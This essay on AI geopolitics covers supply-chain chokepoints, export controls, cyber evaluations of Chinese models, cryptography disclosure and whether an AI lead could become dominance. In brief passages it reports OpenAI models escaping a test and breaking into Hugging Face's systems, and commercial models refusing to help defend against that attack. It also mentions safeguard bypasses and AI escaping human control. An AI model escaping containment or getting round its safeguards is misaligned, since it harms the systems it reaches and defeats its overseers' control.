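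Hirschman's best-known example was Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of German trade. Losing this trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a minor problem for Germany. Both countries gained from the trade, but Bulgaria's large gain made it vulnerable, because a country that can no longer trade with a partner loses what it gained from that trade.

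Dependence gives power only if it is unequal. In the earlier two-good example, trade doubled both countries' incomes, so ending it would halve both, and neither could credibly threaten the other. The model in *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) also traces leverage to unequal dependence on imports. One side can exploit a dispute after the other has built its economy around the trade.

Hirschman mostly considered pairs of countries, while Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who coined the term "weaponized interdependence" in 2019, looked at networks. Banks around the world send payment instructions through one Belgian company, SWIFT, because other banks do. States with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or shut others out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under European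 sanctions that the United States had pressed for. A *chokepoint*, in this sense, is a product or service that others need and few can supply.

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger turned these ideas into a formal theory. In their theory, a powerful government can threaten to have many of its companies stop serving a customer at the same time, and use that threat to demand concessions, such as a political favour or a boycott of its rival. The customer will agree to anything that hurts it less than being cut off, so the harm from being cut off limits the government's power. Economies of scale increase both the gains from trade and this power, because they make every other supplier a poor substitute.

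Their theory also implies that a country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply. A standard formula for buyers who use several suppliers shows this pattern, which depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how readily buyers switch. With an elasticity of 5, a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's price relative to the others' reduces its sales by about 5 per cent relative to theirs. The table gives the share of a product's value that buyers lose when the dominant supplier disappears and they spend the same budget on the remaining suppliers' products.

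| Dominant supplier's share | Hard to replace (elasticity 2) | Fairly easy (5) | Easy (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 16% | 7% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 15% |
| 99% | 99% | 68% | 37% |

An 80 per cent market share can mean a loss of 80 per cent or of 15 per cent, depending on how easily customers can switch. Market share alone is therefore a poor guide to power, as it is to income. If customers can switch fairly easily, going from 80 to 99 per cent at least doubles the loss, so the last few points of share matter most.

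### The chokepoints of AI

AI depends on a long chain of suppliers, and those that would be hardest to replace are mostly far removed from model development. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with a bloc it calls the G7+, made up of the United States, its main allies and a few other partners.

China's strength is in raw materials. Rhodium counts it as the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 critical minerals. Nearly all permanent magnets of the strongest kind contain small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths refined almost entirely in China. These magnets go into robots, phones and the machines that make chips. In October 2025 Beijing announced that companies anywhere in the world would need its permission to ship products containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese dysprosium or terbium. Rhodium doubts that China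 could enforce this everywhere, but thinks the threat of using it against chosen targets might be enough.

China then postponed the measure for a year as part of a trade truce, and Washington suspended a new rule extending US export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The episode is good evidence that control over a cheap but essential input can win concessions even from the United States.

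Small markets can be the most vulnerable. China makes about 79 per cent of the world's germanium. Germanium is a by-product of zinc production and the world uses very little of it, so few companies outside China had a reason to produce it. It goes into the core of fibre-optic cable, and a rack of AI processors can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack. In 2023 China restricted exports of germanium and gallium in response to American chip controls.

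The United States and its partners have the advantage in making chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it does not sell them to China. China owns many older foreign machines, which need spare parts and would gradually fail without regular servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from providing parts or servicing for restricted equipment.

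Taiwan's TSMC has more than eleven times the capacity for chips finer than 7 nanometres that Huawei and its Chinese partner SMIC have for 7-nanometre chips. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85 per cent of it, and America's Micron makes the rest. Much of what people call American power over chips therefore belongs to Dutch, Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese companies. Washington can use that power only if it has the help of those companies' governments or the means to pressure them.

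American companies have a stronger position of their own in cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet. Rhodium cites an estimate that in April 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China had 15 per cent and all other countries had 10 per cent. A customer can move its data from one American provider to another, but if Washington cut off access to all of them at once, there would not be enough capacity elsewhere.

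Using a chokepoint also gives the target a reason to escape it. Foreign toolmakers still supply about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment, but the five largest foreign firms' sales there have shrunk by about 3 per cent a year since mid-2024, while China's own top five have grown by 36 per cent a year. The West is likewise trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals, though a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open. A supplier's power lasts roughly as long as its customers take to replace it, which for an AI model can be a matter of days.

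The United States and China depend on each other, so both have to expect retaliation. Rhodium warns that China could answer the MATCH Act by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which toolmakers need. Either country would overestimate its power if it counted its own chokepoints and ignored the other's.

### Would 80 per cent of the world's AI give leverage?

AI models give a country less power over its customers than chips or servers do. Rhodium Group finds that customers can switch models much more easily than they can replace chips or servers, and businesses already shift work between OpenAI and Anthropic. The American cryptocurrency company Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI, partly by sending routine work to cheap Chinese models by default. In 2025, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, compared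 with 31 per cent for American ones. This popularity gives China influence but very little power to cut anyone off, because a customer that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its maker or any government does.

The closest thing to a test came on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. It believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that the flaws found using this method were minor and that other public models could find them too.

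Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the standoff over the order ended after 18 days, when Anthropic added a filter to block one technique that Amazon researchers had flagged. The order showed that the United States could make a leading model unavailable worldwide within hours, though it was not coercion, because Washington had made no demand of any foreign government.

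It also showed the limits of that power. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working, and American customers lost access along with foreign ones. Carrying out a threat to do this again would hurt an American company and its domestic users at least as much as most of its targets. Rhodium thinks the episode made Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because nobody can withdraw them.

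A more serious threat would cover every American company at once, as in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's theory. Suppose American companies had the 80 per cent of the world market that Sacks wanted. If the threat were carried out, foreign customers could not switch to another American model and would have to use Chinese or European models or their own. Rhodium estimates that the best Chinese models have been between three and fourteen months behind the American frontier since 2023. For routine office work, that delay suggests a loss of perhaps 15 per cent of the value of AI, roughly as in the right-hand column of the table above. If a country spent 2 per cent of its income on AI, the loss would be 0.3 per cent of its income, which is unpleasant but hardly enough to make a government abandon an important interest. Customers who had built their work around one company's products would lose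 more, at least at first.

The loss would be much greater where only the best product is good enough, which could happen in cyber defense. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked commercial models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it contained the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran itself. That substitute was good enough, but a defender using a model several months old might fail against a more capable attacker.

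The table also assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone at the old price. If American companies had 80 per cent of the market and withdrew, the others would have to expand fivefold, which would require chips and data centres. A hospital in Brazil could download a Chinese model in an afternoon but might have nowhere to run it if American cloud companies had left as well. An 80 per cent share of AI use would therefore give the United States considerable leverage if it also controlled the computers, but much less if it only had popular models.

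Switching providers offers no protection against the panopticon effect, because a customer cannot take back what it has already revealed. A company that runs most of the world's AI could see contracts, computer code and government drafts as customers typed them in, and its government might demand access. Models that customers run on their own machines mostly avoid this problem, so here too the power comes more from operating the service than from inventing the model.

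### Countries without frontier models

For most countries, the security premise rests on the danger of depending on another country's AI and has little to do with who comes first. They cannot overtake the United States or China, and denying either one a deal would hardly change the balance between them. They would still be dependent if a friendly country won.

The reaction to the June order came mostly from America's allies. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, described European and Canadian leaders' alarm that Washington could interrupt their projects at will, and DW, the German broadcaster, reported that European lawmakers also used the phrase "kill switch". *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a complaint that British hospitals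 had been trying out the technology and now could not. The order made an existing worry more urgent, as the European Commission had already proposed measures that month to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud services and AI.

Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), a Cambridge University essay published three weeks after the order, argues that talk of an arms race harms these "middle powers", meaning all rich and middle-income countries except the United States and China. The leading AI companies are competing for market share, but according to the essay, people mistakenly treat this as a contest between nations. Middle powers then seem to have to choose a side, when they would do better to identify exactly which foreign suppliers they depend on and prepare alternatives.

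The essay's examples are modest. Vietnam supports a national technology company, FPT, and research on models for its own language, but also works with foreign partners. India built its own public digital systems and now sells them abroad. Britain has strong research but poorly coordinated policy, since it chose AI as an industry for growing British companies while easing enforcement of competition law against the dominant foreign ones. The essay also recommends supporting open-source models and using government purchases to give domestic suppliers their first customers.

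Rhodium wants many of the same countries to take a side. It argues that only a coalition can match the size of China's market and factories, and that its members should buy from one another to make new mines and plants profitable. This is persuasive for minerals, because no middle power alone uses enough germanium to sustain a producer. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger give another reason to coordinate. When countries protect themselves separately, each makes the world market smaller and less efficient for the others, so together they can lose more than necessary.

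But a coalition led by Washington would not reduce other countries' dependence on Washington. The American government has already made some trade deals conditional on support for its export controls, which it interprets as ruling out Huawei's AI chips. Rhodium reports that Huawei had little success selling even small numbers of them to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia because of the risk of American retaliation. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built and governed. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are partial exceptions, because both great powers need what they make.

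Other middle powers can still protect themselves cheaply against losing access to models. In the right-hand column of the table, a country that gets 99 per cent of its AI from one foreign supplier would lose 37 per cent of its value in a cut-off, but only 15 per cent if it had kept a fifth of its business elsewhere. It would need working alternatives and some computers under its own control, which cost far less than developing a frontier model. A country can't protect its supply of chips and rare earths as cheaply, because it would have to pay for a second source years before it knew whether it needed one.

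## What a lead in AI is worth militarily, and how long it lasts

For most countries, the main danger is that a foreign supplier will cut them off. The United States and China must also consider a war with each other, in which having the better model could matter a great deal. Furman doubted that most users need the best model, but he made an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage. The strategic case for racing depends on how large that exception is and how long a lead lasts.

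### Where the second best may fail

An accountant with a six-month-old model can still finish the accounts, whatever model a foreign accountant has, but a hacker's success depends on how good the defenders are. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates models on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of completing a task. Suppose the same scale described attacks on a computer network, with the defenders' skill in place of the task's difficulty. An attacker and a defender with equal ratings would each win half the time, and an attacker 400 points ahead would win about ten times out of eleven. If both sides then improved by 1,000 points, those odds would stay the same, because the contest is zero-sum and only the gap between the two sides matters.

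Tests have found gaps of this kind. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best American models at ordinary programming, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much weaker at attacking computers. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading models ran code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

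The British and American institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest public models finished it in six or seven. The network had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way in, so the test measured the models' skill but did not show what would happen in a war.

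Both governments take the danger seriously. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months, not years, away. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could help find and exploit flaws in software, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

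The same reasoning applies to spying and weapons. An agency that could analyse all its intercepted messages, instead of a sample, would learn more of a rival's plans, and the rival would lose that much secrecy. Amodei has argued that Chinese developers with a lead could be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need drones and cyber defenses to match China's, but complains that Amodei skips the steps between a better model and military domination. Those steps include manufacturing the drones and getting them to the battlefield.

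### Code-breaking

During the Second World War, Britain read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine and kept this secret, because Germany could have changed the system if it had found out. A secret method of breaking a code is *rivalrous*, meaning it loses value to its owner when someone else gets it. But when both sides rely on the same code, they also share an interest in repairing it.

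AI has recently made this conflict more pressing. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from an internal model that had found a new attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers. The model had also found proofs that supported the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack did not break the new American standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) describes separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use. American officials responded to these by urging a faster move to newer systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

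The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

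An agency in the NSA's position has a difficult choice if it finds a way to break a code that both the United States and China use. Suppose reading Chinese messages benefits America by 10 units a month. Once China finds the method too, its reading of American messages harms America by 30 units a month, for a net loss of 20. Suppose also that China needs six months to find the method and America needs two years to replace the code.

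If America starts replacing the code at once, it gains 60 in the first six months and loses 360 in the next eighteen, a net loss of 300. If it waits until China has the method, it gains the same 60 but then loses 480, a net loss of 420. Waiting would make sense only if replacing the code were quick. If it took three months, for example, America could exploit the method for three months, then start replacing the code and finish just as China caught up.

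Real replacements take years, because banks, hospitals and ministries have to change their equipment. The short lead and the slowness of repair are both reasons to put repair first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) similarly argues for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

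Secrets can also leak. The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use. In 2017 unknown people published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and weeks later criminals used the tool in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

This reasoning does not apply to a code that only China uses. America would lose nothing by leaving such a code unrepaired, so a way to break it would be a purely rivalrous advantage. The strategic case holds for part of cryptography, but a government that treated every discovery as a weapon would leave its own citizens exposed.

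### Three sizes of advantage

People who say that a lead in AI would be dangerous may have very different advantages in mind.

| Advantage | What it allows | How long the lead must last | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge in battle | Winning a particular fight | Weeks or months | American stealth aircraft over Iraq in 1991 |
| Lasting shift in the balance of power | Outproducing and deterring a rival | Years or decades | American industry in the twentieth century |
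| Decisive strategic advantage | Dominating every rival | Long enough to disarm them | None so far |

The evidence is strongest for an edge in battle. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that a lead of months could decide whether an attack on a computer network succeeds. That lead could matter a great deal in a crisis over Taiwan, but little if the crisis came a year later.

For most weapons, a military lead also depends on how quickly armed forces adopt what companies invent. Suppose an American company develops a better model for guiding drones and a Chinese company matches it seven months later. If the American forces take 18 months to field it and the Chinese forces take nine, China will have the better drones after 16 months, two months before the United States. Cyber operations need little new equipment, so a lead in models carries over to them more directly.

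Bauschard adds that to give a military advantage, a capability has to work reliably outside tests, overcome the other side's countermeasures and be available in large numbers. A rank on a general leaderboard shows none of these. Russia and Ukraine have both fielded drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, as Arbel and Tokson note, so neither country has that ability to itself.

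### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia would require a way to defeat their nuclear deterrents. A deterrent works if a country can still destroy the attacker's cities after a surprise attack. To defeat it, an attacker must find and destroy nearly all the weapons, block the order to launch them, or shoot them down in flight. AI might help with each of these by searching sonar and satellite data for submarines and missile trucks, breaking into command systems, and guiding interceptors.

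In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, could undermine its rivals' deterrents. They expect rivals who saw this coming to sabotage that state's AI projects first. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy accept that AI could help an attacker but doubt that it would make a first strike safe. Arbel and Tokson also doubt this, because many Chinese, American and Russian nuclear systems are not connected to networks that hackers could reach.

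A first strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose the defender has 200 missiles and AI gives the attacker a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average two will survive, and the chance that none does is only 13 per cent. If the attacker's defenses then stop nine out of ten of the surviving missiles, there is still an 18 per cent chance that at least one gets through, possibly carrying several warheads.

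This calculation treats each missile separately. A single breakthrough might reveal every submarine or disable the whole command system at once, which would greatly improve an attacker's odds. But the attacker could not rehearse the strike, and the defender would have strong reason to keep its countermeasures secret. An AI system would have to make the attack work and also convince a government to risk its cities on it.

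Nobody has shown that AI can do this, and the physical difficulties are a good reason to doubt that it will happen soon. Predictions about systems far more capable than today's are less certain. AI is more likely to make submarines only somewhat easier to find. If it did, their owner might build more missiles or plan to launch them earlier in a crisis, which would make both countries less safe without giving either a decisive advantage.

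A lead in AI also has to become decisive before the other side catches up. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to follow American ones closely, so America would soon lose its monopoly unless the advantage were decisive immediately.

In the Lowy Institute article, Sam Roggeveen argues that the value of being first also depends on the conflict. The Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. It is less clear that being second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

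### How far behind China is

The lasting-lead premise requires that a country have enough time to use its lead before rivals catch up. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

Estimates for 2026 depend heavily on the tests. The ones below come from CAISI's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and an analysis of Kimi K3 by the commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

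| Chinese model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Chosen by CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, all subjects | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, cyber only | About 4 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |

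Developers can prepare their models for well-known public tests, but some of CAISI's tests are secret. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics competitions, with both scoring above 95 per cent. On a secret test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek's technical paper, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, puts the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months", which is longer than the company's own choice of tests would suggest.

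The two indexes for Kimi K3 also measure different things. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short programming tasks and tasks for AI agents, so scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness. The Epoch index gives more credit for hard problems. A business choosing a model may reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index, but the Epoch index is closer to what a military planner needs to know.

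Small differences in scores have led some people to declare the gap closed. Stanford University's AI Index report, quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7 per cent in March. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But ABC News reports that Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index within two months, as American companies released newer models.

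In October, another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same ranking (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It came within three points of the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report. But a month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that China's lag could grow to nine months because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on copying.

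All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A planner would rather know how long China will need to match the best American model. If the leader took five months to gain a 20-point lead and the follower improves half as fast, the follower will need ten months to gain those 20 points. Scaling01 estimated that Chinese companies would need between 6.6 and 12.5 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026.

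American companies also have models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the company announced it. The American government may gain access to such models early, so the gap that matters for security could be somewhat longer than the gap between public models.

A lead of a few months is also worth more the faster AI improves, because it means a larger gap in ability. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind the American frontier in cyber skills, less than its overall lag. But American models had improved so quickly in those months that Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on the test with flaws in Chrome, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent.

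### How a lead leaks away

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology by copying, purchase, publication or theft. In AI it has often begun with publication. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies also learn from models that others release for anyone to download. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's Llama, and Meta later reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built its models.

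Another channel is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody outside those companies knows how much this helped them. Scaling01 notes that Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones in late 2025. Distillation could explain this, but it could also be because it is easier to follow than to lead.

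Distillation copies only the abilities that the stronger model shows in its answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with hacking, so people who copied Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is one reason Kimi K3 did well on ordinary tests but poorly at cyberattacks. If so, military skills may spread more slowly than civilian ones. The evidence is mixed, however, because 박 reports that a DeepSeek model came second in a cybersecurity ranking in October.

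Theft could get around such safeguards. AI models are stored in the networked data centers of private companies, and Arbel and Tokson consider them easier to steal than nuclear secrets kept in government buildings. They also doubt that most companies could keep out a determined foreign intelligence agency. Spies inside the American atomic bomb project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

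A leader can help its followers even if it publishes nothing and nobody steals from it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on hard problems by reasoning for longer before it answered. Researchers had suspected that this would work, but they did not know whether it was worth a large investment. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but o1's success showed that the investment was worthwhile. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader's success shows its followers what to work on, so speeding up the leader can also speed up its followers.

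This argument shows that each advance may soon spread, but not that the leader will change. If China always matches American advances six months later, the United States can stay six months ahead for as long as it keeps making new ones. A permanent lead of that size could help in any crisis, but it would not grow into domination by itself. Whether AI research done by AI could widen the gap is a separate question.

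Some technologies have spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson give two examples, ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and stealth aircraft. The United States had a working stealth aircraft, the F-117, in the early 1980s, and China put its first stealth fighter into service in 2017. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999, and pieces of it reportedly reached Russia and China. But engineers could not learn from the wreckage everything they needed to know about making the materials and assembling them precisely. Both technologies depend on factories, large investments and skills learned by practice.

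AI methods spread easily through papers and people, but a lead in computing power is harder to copy, more like a lead in stealth aircraft. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, puts American companies' computing power for AI at about seven times that of Chinese companies. Even if both countries had the same model, the United States could therefore run far more copies of it, and its agencies could use them to search far more software for flaws.

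That advantage in quantity may last longer than any advantage in quality, but it is not secure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers took about $3 billion in chips to China through Malaysia. Arbel and Tokson add that o1 moved part of the competition from computing power to better methods, where Chinese companies could innovate with fewer chips.

The lead over other potential enemies is short as well. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. Anyone can download the open-weight models, including North Korea, and CAISI warns that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Winning a race against China would therefore do little to keep dangerous abilities from smaller states and criminals.

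### Inventing AI and using it

Power may also depend less on inventing a technology than on using it well. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument, and the article by Prasad and Welch refers readers to an interview with him. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies raise a country's power only as they spread through many industries over decades, and that this matters more than dominating a new industry and collecting its profits, which is the more common explanation for a country's rise. In his view, the country that gains most has enough engineers and technicians to adapt the technology to ordinary work.

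Ding's cases include the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the new chemical industry but the United States became the strongest economy. American factories had adopted machine tools more widely, and American schools trained many mechanical engineers. Japan did very well in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States spread computers more widely through its economy and kept its lead.

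If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in frontier models will have little effect on the long-run balance of power. Training people and helping ordinary companies adopt AI will matter more. The argument is weaker when applied to security, because AI may spread faster than the technologies Ding studied, which took decades, and because some military uses need few users. One intelligence agency with the best model could do great damage before most factories had adopted any. Ding's theory is therefore a better guide to lasting shifts in power than to an advantage in battle.

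Kahl expects the United States and China to lead in different parts of AI. American companies have the most capable models and the most computing power. Chinese companies may do better at selling cheaper models around the world and putting AI into robots, vehicles and factories. Kahl calls this an "asymmetric" form of AI bipolarity. He thought it became more likely when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, because the chips would give Chinese companies good enough computing power for these uses.

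Such a split could leave the United States ahead in hacking and intelligence, and China ahead in making large numbers of autonomous drones. Each country would have reason to fear the other, but neither could assume its strength would make up for its weakness. An American lead in language models would not by itself close a gap in drone production. Bauschard objects to treating models as decisive while ignoring manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances.

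### What a leader would do with its advantage

Many advocates of an American lead assume that democracies would use a lead better than China would. They have good reason to fear a Chinese lead. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so Taiwan's people have much more to fear from Chinese superiority than from American superiority. China's government also faces no free elections, independent courts or free press that might restrain it.

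But how a government treats its own citizens doesn't fully predict how it will treat foreigners. The June order against Anthropic worried American allies, including Canada and European countries. Elected leaders might also use very capable AI to escape the courts and elections that restrain them. The argument for democratic leadership therefore depends on courts and elections still restraining leaders who have this technology, and it is stronger for a country that puts legal controls on its own use of AI.

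The advocates must also explain what the lead is for. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win a military AI race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Unless the United States is willing to do one of these things, its lead will be temporary and China will eventually gain the same abilities. If it is willing, the policy is a plan for a war of domination, and voters should know that. China would then also have reason to act before the United States was ready.

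A leader has less extreme options. It can use its advantage to repair its own networks first, to deter an attack for as long as the lead lasts, or to bargain for limits on the most dangerous uses. The United States was in a similar position between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, which would have let America keep its bombs until the controls were working. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin despite the American monopoly.

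That history gives some support to the belief that a democracy can hold a great advantage without using it for conquest. It also shows how little such an advantage may achieve when its owner is unwilling to use it. The comparison is also limited because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can make plans of its own. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet, as Bauschard objects, he assumes that the same systems would obey the Chinese government if China were ahead. An AI system capable of disarming a nuclear power would endanger any government that could not control it, including the one that built it.

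## Whether very fast growth would turn an economic lead into dominance

A country might also dominate others without disarming them, by growing until their economies hardly mattered. In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could produce almost everything in the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. If it could, a rival's wealth would itself become a threat, and the separation between wealth and power in Krugman's critique would no longer hold. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative.

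### Growth that speeds up with size

Modern economies have grown roughly *exponentially*, by about the same percentage each year. Suppose two economies start at 30 and 20 and both grow by 3 per cent a year. After 30 years they reach about 73 and 49, so the larger is still one and a half times the size of the smaller.

Davidson expects this to change after *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. He also assumes robots that can do physical work. Today a richer country can build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers to use them. With AGI, it could spend its income on AI systems and robots that do people's work. These would produce more income, which would pay for more of them, and better technology would make each round faster. Growth would then be *superexponential*, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

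He illustrates this with a formula for an economy's size after *t* years:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant (0.001 in the table). The formula implies that an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so bigger economies grow faster.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
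| 0 | 30 | 3% | 20 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 4.3% | 25 | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 7.5% | 33 | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 30% | 50 | 5% | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 300% | 59 | 5.9% | 51 |

Under the formula, the larger economy becomes infinite four months after the last row, a point economists call a *singularity*. No real economy can become infinite, so the formula can describe only a period before something runs out.

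Both economies are on the same path. The smaller one reaches 50 in year 30, and the larger one passed 50 in year 13, so the smaller is always about 17 years behind. As growth accelerates, the economies grow more in 17 years, so a short lead in time could become a large lead in size. A country whose whole economy was seven months ahead, as American AI models have been on average, would be less than 2 per cent larger at today's growth rates. It would be 50 per cent larger if output doubled every year, and 128 times as large if output doubled every month.

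### What the leader would have to control

The formula treats each country in isolation. When countries trade, Davidson argues, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

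Davidson thinks the United States could pass half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold as it industrialised, and if America's economy grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world, it would have about 70 per cent of the total. But Britain's rise from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900 took four centuries and left it far short of half, which weakens the precedent.

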